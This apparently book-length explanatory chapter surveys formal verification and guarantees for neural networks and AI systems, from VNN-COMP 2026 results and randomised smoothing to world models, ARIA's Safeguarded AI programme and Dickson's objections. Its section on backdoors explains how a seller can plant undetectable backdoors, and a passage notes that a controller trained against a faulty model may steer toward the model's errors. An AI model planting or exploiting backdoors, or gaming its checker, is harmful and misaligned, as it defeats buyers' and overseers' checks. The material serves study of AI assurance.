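| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 |

Only the last box still fails. Dividing it into four again gives upper bounds of 1.5, 1.25, 1.25 and 1, which completes the proof with seven boxes. Smaller boxes would bring the bound closer to 1, but no finite number of boxes would bring it to exactly 1.

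A method called CROWN avoids much of this work by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, h₂ is never less than half of x₁ + x₂ − 1. So y is at most (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1, and no branching is needed. Any fraction from 0 to 1 could replace the half and still give a correct bound, but 0 would give a looser upper bound of 2. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the fractions that give the tightest bounds.

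On larger networks, even the best fractions leave some slack, so the leading tools combine this method with branching. The method alone is sound but incomplete, so it may return "unknown" when a property is true. Adding branching lets the tools settle every case for ReLU networks, given enough time.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

A verifier can also branch on the states of the hidden units. Each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs 0. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

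In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an algorithm that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is *NP-complete*. If a violation exists, the input that causes it is a certificate anyone can check by running the network. Safety depends on showing that no violation exists, and nobody knows of a certificate for this that is always short.

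Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs, which describe the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property they checked is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds, the network never advises "clear of conflict".

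These networks are now a standard test in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a network and a property. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

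### The 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

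| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence does not change its label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice in certain encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions roughly respect the grid's limits as demand varies | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label | 123 of 200 |
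| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table but failed on 77 of 200 images for two of the smaller ones. Those two are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and their calculations are harder to bound than those of ReLU units. The rates also depend on how the organisers and contributors chose the problems. The transformer and CIFAR-100 sets exclude images that a simple method could already verify, while the small sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the track.

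The power-flow predictors are closest to what a grid operator needs. They predict a solution for a given pattern of demand, and the verifier must show that the worst violation of the limits on power balance, lines, generators and voltage stays within a tolerance. The winner proved this in 62 cases and refuted it in 6. Each proof covers every pattern of demand within a small range of one starting pattern, although Ladner and colleagues note that these variations do not exactly match physical laws.

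Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. When the permitted change was 8/255, a similar network labelled only 57.2% of the images correctly, and the share with a proof fell to 35.5%.

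#### Trusting the verifier

When a tool reports that a property is false, the organisers check the result by running the network on the tool's counterexample. When a tool reports that a property is true, they have nothing to check, so the result stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some researchers have begun to produce proofs of such results, and the organisers hope eventually to require them.

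Some tools gave wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had only one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 writing most of the code.

The tool ACT claimed to prove the property for all 200 images in the transformer set, where no other tool managed more than 123. This could be a real advance, but the set would rarely expose a false claim because the people who proposed it had removed most images with counterexamples. ACT also made 10 errors on other sets. Someone who needs to rely on one of those 200 results should ask for a proof that an independent program can check.

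Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and two computers may round differently. A property that holds by a tiny margin in theory could fail on the real machine, so proving a slightly stricter limit than required is safer.

### Randomised smoothing

Another method, *randomised smoothing*, gives a guarantee for networks of any size without looking inside them. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to the resulting "smoothed" classifier instead of the original network.

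Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far someone can change the input without changing the smoothed label. Suppose the noise in each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common label appears with probability at least p, which is more than half. Then the label stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

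The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the label from all others. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the right side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original input, a distance of 1.16. Moving the input that far would place it on the boundary, where only half of the copies get the right label. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary is worse.

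The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values changes each by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee doesn't cover changing a single pixel from black to white, which is a distance of 1.73. It also doesn't cover most rotations or changes of lighting, because these change many pixels by much more than 0.003.

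Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so people estimate it from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee therefore combines a theorem with a statistical estimate that has a small, known chance of being wrong. It also doesn't establish that the label is right, since a smoothed classifier can be provably consistent in mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

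More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the inputs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

### Short proofs and rare failures

The guarantees so far mostly cover small regions around particular inputs. People may also want to prove how often a network is right over all its inputs, and understanding how the network works can make that proof much shorter.

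In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove properties of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a program can prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million lists, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists grow. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work.

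Useful proofs lie between these extremes. Gross and colleagues used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out what the parts of a network compute. Their networks gave most weight to the largest number in a list and copied it to the output. A proof can therefore calculate the most the smaller numbers could affect the result, without checking every list. They compared 102 ways of building such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantees were stronger when the explanation matched the network more faithfully.

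The main difficulty was noise that the explanation did not account for. Suppose a network has 100 small leftover effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If their signs are random, their total is usually about 1 in size, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof will still fail. Larger networks have far more of these effects, so it is unclear whether the method can scale. The proofs in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, described at the start, also cover only small trained blocks, not whole language models.

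#### Estimates without a proof

Other researchers estimate, rather than prove, how often a language model fails. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from a small set of prompts to the much larger number a model receives in use. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that neither approach guarantees accurate estimates.

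Nazeri and colleagues instead look for bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The simplest approach is to sample replies. If none of 10,000 replies is harmful, a standard formula gives 99% confidence that the probability is below about 1 in 1,900. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 5.3 million replies, all harmless. The result also depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the replies are. In one of their examples, the model gave no harmful replies at one temperature and four at another.

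Their own method proves a lower bound on the probability that a language model will write a harmful reply. A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method steers the model towards harmful replies, then calculates how likely the unsteered model would be to write each one. If it finds three with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in ten million, the total probability of harm must be at least 3.5 in ten million. The steering can be crude, because missing some harmful replies lowers the bound but doesn't make it false.

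A lower bound like this can show that a model is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful replies. Showing that it is safe requires an upper bound, which still comes from sampling. Both bounds also depend on a classifier or a person to decide which replies are harmful.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The seller of a trained network could have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key get whatever answer they want by making small changes to an input. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

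Their first result is about a buyer who can only run the network. If secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security requires, a seller can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the altered version behaves differently. The seller can easily produce such inputs with a key.

The second result covers a buyer who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks trained by a method called random Fourier features, and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem known as continuous learning with errors. The seller tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing.

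This also limits proofs that a network resists small changes to its input. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored networks as resistant, because a small change to almost any input can alter their answers. By the theorem, no efficient test can tell these networks from honest ones of the same kind, so a verifier that is both efficient and sound must also fail to certify nearly all the honest ones.

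This means that no acceptance test can give a buyer a general assurance that a network has no backdoor. It doesn't mean that networks on sale usually have one, or that a careless backdoor would escape notice. The second result doesn't cover the way companies train language models, so it is still unknown whether a buyer who has a language model's weights could find every backdoor.

The buyer can still train the network herself, or supervise the training, including the choice of random numbers. She can also add noise to the inputs, much as in randomised smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can neutralise some backdoors without finding them. And she can put fixed limits on the network's outputs at run time, which apply regardless of what the network contains.

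### Proving which network ran

Companies often run a network on their own computers and send customers only the answers. A customer might want evidence that an answer came from the advertised network and not a cheaper one. A *cryptographic proof of inference* can provide this evidence. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the network's weights and sends each answer with a proof that the network with that fingerprint produced it from the customer's input.

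*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing these proofs typically adds an overhead of at least 1,000 times the original computation. One system takes about 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster system, zkGPT, which takes less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Its proofs are only about 101 kilobytes, but it does not yet handle long replies.

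Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to milliseconds by checking only a sample. The company commits to a record of every unit's value during the calculation. The customer follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks each unit on it against the published weights. In their experiments, this always caught networks that behaved very differently from the advertised one. The evidence that a cleverer cheat would fail is also experimental, so the guarantee is weaker than a full proof's, though repeated checks strengthen it.

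None of these proofs shows that the network behaves well. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish whether a program ran on a given input from whether it does what its user intended. A cryptographic proof shows only that the program ran on that input. A network with a backdoor would pass every time, because the company did run it.

The proofs are most useful after someone has verified or audited a particular network, because they can then show that customers' answers come from that network. For example, they could expose a lender that shows auditors a fair network but uses a biased one for its customers.

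### Cost or specification

Verifiers can now prove that an aircraft collision-avoidance network gives certain advice in certain encounters, or that a classifier gives an image the same label when its pixels change slightly. People want very different properties from a general-purpose model, such as telling the truth and not helping anyone commit a crime.

The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition come closest to this, but still fall far short. Some of them detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier labels those. The researchers who built the set rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing their numbers. The property to prove is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. It held for 418 boxes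 and failed for 662. Even where it holds, a user could rephrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues identify two obstacles to going further. One is the size of large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters has about 700 times as many as the largest network in the competition and nearly 8 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Memory is already a limit at smaller sizes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any of its bounds.

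The other obstacle is that the properties we want are harder to define for models that generate text. With unlimited computing power, a verifier could determine whether any single-letter change to a given prompt would alter the model's most likely reply. But it still couldn't prove that the model never helps a criminal, because nobody can write down what counts as help.

People could use a trained classifier to define a harmful reply, but the claim "the model never writes a reply that the classifier calls harmful" would nearly always be false. Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so they also give some to every harmful reply. The claim would have to be that the probability of writing a reply the classifier calls harmful stays below a limit for every prompt. Even a proof of that would inherit the classifier's mistakes.

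Computing time is the main obstacle to a proof for narrow networks with measurable inputs and outputs, and the ACAS Xu results show that better algorithms and hardware can reduce it. General-purpose models lack a specification to check against, which is a more basic obstacle because faster verifiers would not remove it. Someone who needs a proof today should give the critical decision to a small network or an ordinary program whose inputs and outputs are physical quantities, and use the general-purpose model only for work that other checks can cover.

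## Connecting a proof to the physical world

A proof that a dispatch program never outputs more than 400 covers only the program's output. Customers care whether the lights stay on, which also depends on what the power station does with that output, how much electricity people use, and what breaks. Proving anything about such outcomes requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings.

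The plan for the three-station grid shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose that in the world model, demand can be anything from 560 to 640 MW, each station has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, and the others can make up the loss at once. Any two stations can supply at least 700 MW, which is enough, but a single station can supply at most 500 MW, so a shortage requires at least two failures. The chance of that is about 3 in a million per hour, which makes the chance of at least one shortage over a year about 2.6%.

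Suppose that East and South burn gas from the same pipeline, which fails once in 10,000 hours. The plan is the same, the proof is still correct for the original model, and rechecking the plan's numbers would not reveal the shared pipeline. But the hourly chance of a shortage is about 34 times higher, and the chance of at least one shortage in a year is about 59%.

### World model, specification and verifier

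Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. For the grid, the specification might be that the chance of a shortage stays below 5 in a million per hour, and the verifier would be the short calculation above.

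Under their definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which the grid model failed to do because it left out the pipeline. Where the world model can't be exact, it should overestimate the dangers. None of these three parts requires anyone to understand the AI system.

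ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, contrasted this with ordinary testing in the programme's first thesis. Testers put a finite list of questions to a system and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. The thesis instead wanted a guarantee of the form

P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p, for every C in I,

where I is an infinite set of possible starting conditions, such as every level of demand from 560 to 640 MW. It noted that some useful properties need no world model, such as a network giving the same answer when its input changes slightly. But no property of inputs and outputs alone amounts to physical safety.

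### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, as they do specifications, by how much safety each kind would provide if people managed to build it. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the grid.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | A solver trained on past schedules |
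| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts whether a plan will cause a blackout |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models made by humans | A network that proposes explanations of how failures spread |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The failure model above, once engineers have checked every assumption |
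| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A simplified power station, with a proof that it allows everything physics allows |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The program never outputs more than 400" |

Level 0 has no world model because nobody has written the assumptions down, whereas level 5 has none because its guarantee needs no assumptions. Few outcomes can be guaranteed at level 5. For example, no controller can keep the lights on if all three stations fail, so a guarantee that the lights stay on has to assume that the stations won't all fail.

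A level 1 model adds a second opaque system to the first. Learned models can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, which a new controller may well create.

At levels 2 and 3, people can keep several models and give each a probability. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the stations fail independently, but think there is a 10% chance that two of them share a pipeline. The chance of a shortage is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 103, or about 13 in a million per hour. This is above the limit of 5 in a million, so the verifier rejects the plan until someone checks whether two stations share a pipeline.

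A *sound abstraction*, at level 4, omits detail but covers everything that can happen. A model that limits East to 400 MW is unsound if the real station can briefly reach 410 MW. Proving soundness from the laws of physics would take an enormous amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest working in layers instead, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

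Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these models as programs for people to audit, though making them accurate would be hard. One system can also use a strict model of its sensors and a weaker one of the society around it.

### Allowing for anything a person might do

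Human behaviour is the hardest part of many world models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both easy to interpret and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This approach, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*, assigns no probabilities to the behaviours, so nobody has to predict which one will occur.

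Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop. The model allows a worker to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second and to turn at any moment, so it covers a worker who is distracted, drunk or trying to get hit. While the robot is stopping, it covers at most 0.5 metres and the worker at most 1 metre. If the robot starts to brake whenever the worker comes within 1.5 metres, it will be stationary before they can touch.

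The guarantee doesn't cover a worker who runs. Allowing for workers moving at up to 5 metres per second raises the braking distance to 3 metres, and the robot might then hardly move in a narrow aisle. Covering more behaviours makes the guarantee safer but the system less useful.

The method works because distance protects the worker whatever she decides to do. The method doesn't help much when the harm depends on what people choose to do with an output. If the model of a chatbot's users includes everyone who might misuse a chemistry lesson, the chatbot can't teach chemistry. If the model leaves those users out, the proof doesn't cover the people most likely to cause harm.

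### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of an imperfect world model. Suppose a specification covers *n* steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model, the system will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At each step, a model that has been right so far is right again with probability at least 1 − ε, and multiplying these probabilities over the *n* steps gives the bound.

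A controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in about 12 days.

| ε, the chance of error per step | Guarantee over a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The true probability may be higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. But ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. Suppose exactly one error always occurs, at a random point in the million steps. The chance of an error at any particular step is 1 in a million, but the chance of completing all the steps without an error is zero, not 37%.

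The formula takes ε as given, but a trustworthy value is hard to find. One way to get one is to test the model. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at most 1 in a billion, testers would have to compare the model with reality for about 3 billion steps and find no errors, which would take 95 years at one step a second. The same amount of testing would cover 3,000 runs of the controller, each a million steps long. If the controller completed them all without an accident, testers could conclude with the same confidence that it is 99.9% reliable, without any world model or proof.

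So the proof saves testing only if the model is easier to test than the controller, which it often is. Engineers can compare a grid model with years of records from many grids before they connect the controller to anything, and they can reuse the model for the next controller. But the records come from grids run by older controllers, and a new one may push the grid into states that no record covers. If developers trained the new controller against the model, it may steer the grid towards states where the model is wrong, just as training against a faulty checker favours outputs that the checker wrongly accepts.

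Another way to reduce ε is to have the model allow for a wider range of conditions. Suppose demand falls outside 560 to 640 MW once in 10,000 hours, but outside 500 to 700 MW only once in 10 million. The plan still works with the wider range, because the loss of North leaves exactly 700 MW. The operator gets a much smaller ε without paying for more electricity. The plan would no longer work if the range extended up to 750 MW.

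The per-step ε doesn't account for anything the model leaves out. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something like the shared pipeline, the operator can't claim more than 99% confidence, however small ε is.

Someone who wants to connect a proof to an outcome can use this procedure:

1. State the outcome, such as "no customer loses power".
2. List everything that has to happen between the system's output and that outcome.
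3. Replace each uncertain figure with a range, and each person with a set of behaviours.
4. Compare the model with records that nobody used to build it, including records of accidents.
5. Prove the outcome for the whole model, and report the result with its assumptions and the chance that they are wrong.

The clearest sign of failure is an observation that the model rules out, such as a demand of 710 MW. A monitor can check for such observations while the system runs.

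Critics worry that the world may be too chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for uncertainty in the model, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are possible too. This last argument is weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety model has to cover every plan. An AI system could also have an accurate world model that people cannot audit.

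### Proof as the only path to control

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the much stronger claim that building systems which provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check (one verifier the paper mentions is only 300 lines of Python), so people could demand them even from a system they don't trust.

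Tegmark and Omohundro extend Necula's proof-carrying code to machines. Under a *provable contract*, secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal rule before a device carries it out. A computer chip would not run code that lacked a proof of compliance, and drones, robots and DNA synthesisers would not carry out instructions without one. If a terrorist group used AI to plan an attack with a virus, the group would have to get past a separate check at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

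They expect most of the powerful programs in such a world to be ordinary code with proofs, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn these into the code and proofs. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that only proof can guarantee safety depends partly on what "guarantee" means. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the claim is true by definition, but other methods might still make a system safe enough. They reply that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile AI will very likely find the weakness. Omohundro has also cited Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But a system can be safe in the real world without being safe in every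 situation the axioms allow, so a missing proof may just mean that the axioms leave out a fact needed to prove safety.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of these proposals, and Omohundro answered him. Dickson begins by arguing that proofs apply to symbols, and that engineers who use them today claim little about the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain faults in the code but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

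Omohundro pointed to bridges, which engineers build with confidence from precise rules and tables of material properties. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro wants to put such rules into a proof assistant, so that anyone can check that a design follows them. Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said this was why people need more complete models. The objection matters a great deal when an opaque system produces the design, because nobody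 knows what the system was optimising for.

Dickson's main objection is that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, he argues, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

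Omohundro replied that he wants something much simpler. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that has not been digitally signed by a body that has approved it as safe. The proof would cover the machine's refusal, not the biology. He added that people can often prove limits on a system without simulating it. A weight on a frictionless spring has a constant total energy E, so it can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the stiffness of the spring. With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres.

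This is a good answer for the synthesiser, but it abandons the original claim. We can prove that the machine makes nothing unsigned, but the people who sign still have to judge what is harmful. The spring example is less helpful, since nobody knows of a conserved quantity that limits what a virus does to a population.

Even a perfect model requires data on the state of the world at the start, and Dickson doubts that people can measure it. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need roughly a billion terabytes. Omohundro generally responds to such difficulties by arguing that people should design systems whose safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about whatever already exists. A good design needs less data. The warehouse robot has to measure how far away the worker is,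 but it needs no data about her brain. Omohundro also proposes trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained.

Omohundro applied this to the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A critic answered that no level of detail is obviously right for modelling a ship's power supply. A circuit diagram doesn't show failures, and a model of every atom would be impossible to use. Omohundro conceded that nobody can prevent all physical failures. He said the aim is to put accurate limits on their probability and to contain the damage. This aim is more modest and more achievable than making harm provably impossible.

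Dickson also argues that AI progress won't solve the problem in time. He accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but says the hardest work is modelling and specification. Experts have already spent millions of hours on that work, so machines as capable as human experts may not transform it. Superintelligent machines might, but he argues they would come too late. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge. He noted that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and thought this would make safety applications possible.

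The forecast about theorems, which Dickson had not disputed, has held up well, as the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. AI systems have also become better at writing specifications, at least for small programs. There is much less evidence that they can write trustworthy models of the physical world, so Dickson's objection still applies to those models.

His last objection is about inspection. If a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof, its buyer still has to know that her machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden additions, and she might have to take it apart to find out. Customers who use an AI system over the internet can't inspect anything. Omohundro's answer is secure hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, so that an altered machine can no longer produce valid signatures. Cryptographic proofs of inference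 could also show remote customers which network produced an answer. These methods reduce the inspection needed, but someone still has to trust the factory that made the secure hardware and the tamper sensors.

### Programs as physical processes

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general version of this objection in 1988. Like De Millo and colleagues, he doubted that proofs could establish that programs work, but he didn't base his argument on whether people read the proofs. He argued that the word "program" covers both a logical structure and a physical cause that makes a machine behave in a certain way:

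1. A proof establishes what follows from its axioms.
2. The axioms for an abstract machine are true by definition.
3. Whether a physical computer obeys the same axioms is a fact about the world, which only observation can support.
4. So no proof can establish by itself what a physical computer will do.

Arithmetic has the same limitation. It proves that 50 plus 50 equals 100, but mixing 50 millilitres of alcohol with 50 millilitres of water makes only about 96 millilitres. The sum is correct, but the assumption that the volumes add up is false.

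Fetzer's conclusion still holds. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips where repeatedly accessing some cells changes the contents of neighbouring ones. A provably correct program can still fail on such a chip, because the proof assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it.

However, Fetzer was arguing against the idea that proof could be a *completely* reliable guarantee of how programs perform. His argument doesn't establish how reliable it can be. Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 hours because of faults in its code and once in a million hours because of its hardware. A proof that removes the code faults prevents 99.9% of the failures. Engineers can reduce the remaining failures by using two computers, as long as the two don't share a design fault.

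Experience also suggests that proofs about code can protect physical machines. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attempts to break in. The attackers were testing the physical machines as well as the code, so their attempts provided the kind of observation Fetzer's third step requires.

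### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out to test whether the three-part framework works in practice. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", with AI systems helping experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train controllers that were easy to verify. By the end of the programme, he wanted to demonstrate that this approach could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

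The first thesis also included a larger hope. If such systems could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years, and deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime, countries and companies might agree to use advanced AI only with quantitative guarantees.

Dalrymple wanted to limit applications to fields where the science is settled, people can take the necessary measurements, and small differences in starting conditions don't cause large errors in the predictions. These criteria avoid much of what Dickson later objected to, but they also exclude many of the threats Dickson had in mind.

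| | First thesis, early 2024 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A dedicated effort to adapt AI models for the gatekeeper | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to tooling |
| Tooling | A language and proof checker, mainly for physical control systems | A broader open-source toolkit for fleets of AI agents |
| First applications | Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
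| Wider aim | International agreement on gatekeepers | A society that is harder to harm |

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, attributes the change to AI progressing faster than the programme had expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely.

Dalrymple had explained the first reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The machine-learning effort was meant to give AI systems the skills to use the programme's tools, but he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of those skills anyway. He thought he would probably have rejected every team that applied.

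ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, but let the first-round projects finish. According to the programme's page, the original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong. A safer way to use AI protects people much less if attackers can still use an unsafe one. Strengthening the systems they might attack helps whether or not anyone agrees to use a gatekeeper.

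Neither reason for cancelling the second round was that world models of physical systems had failed. But by cancelling it, ARIA gave up much of the evidence that could have shown whether they work. Physical control systems remain a later aim of the programme, which is due to end in 2027.

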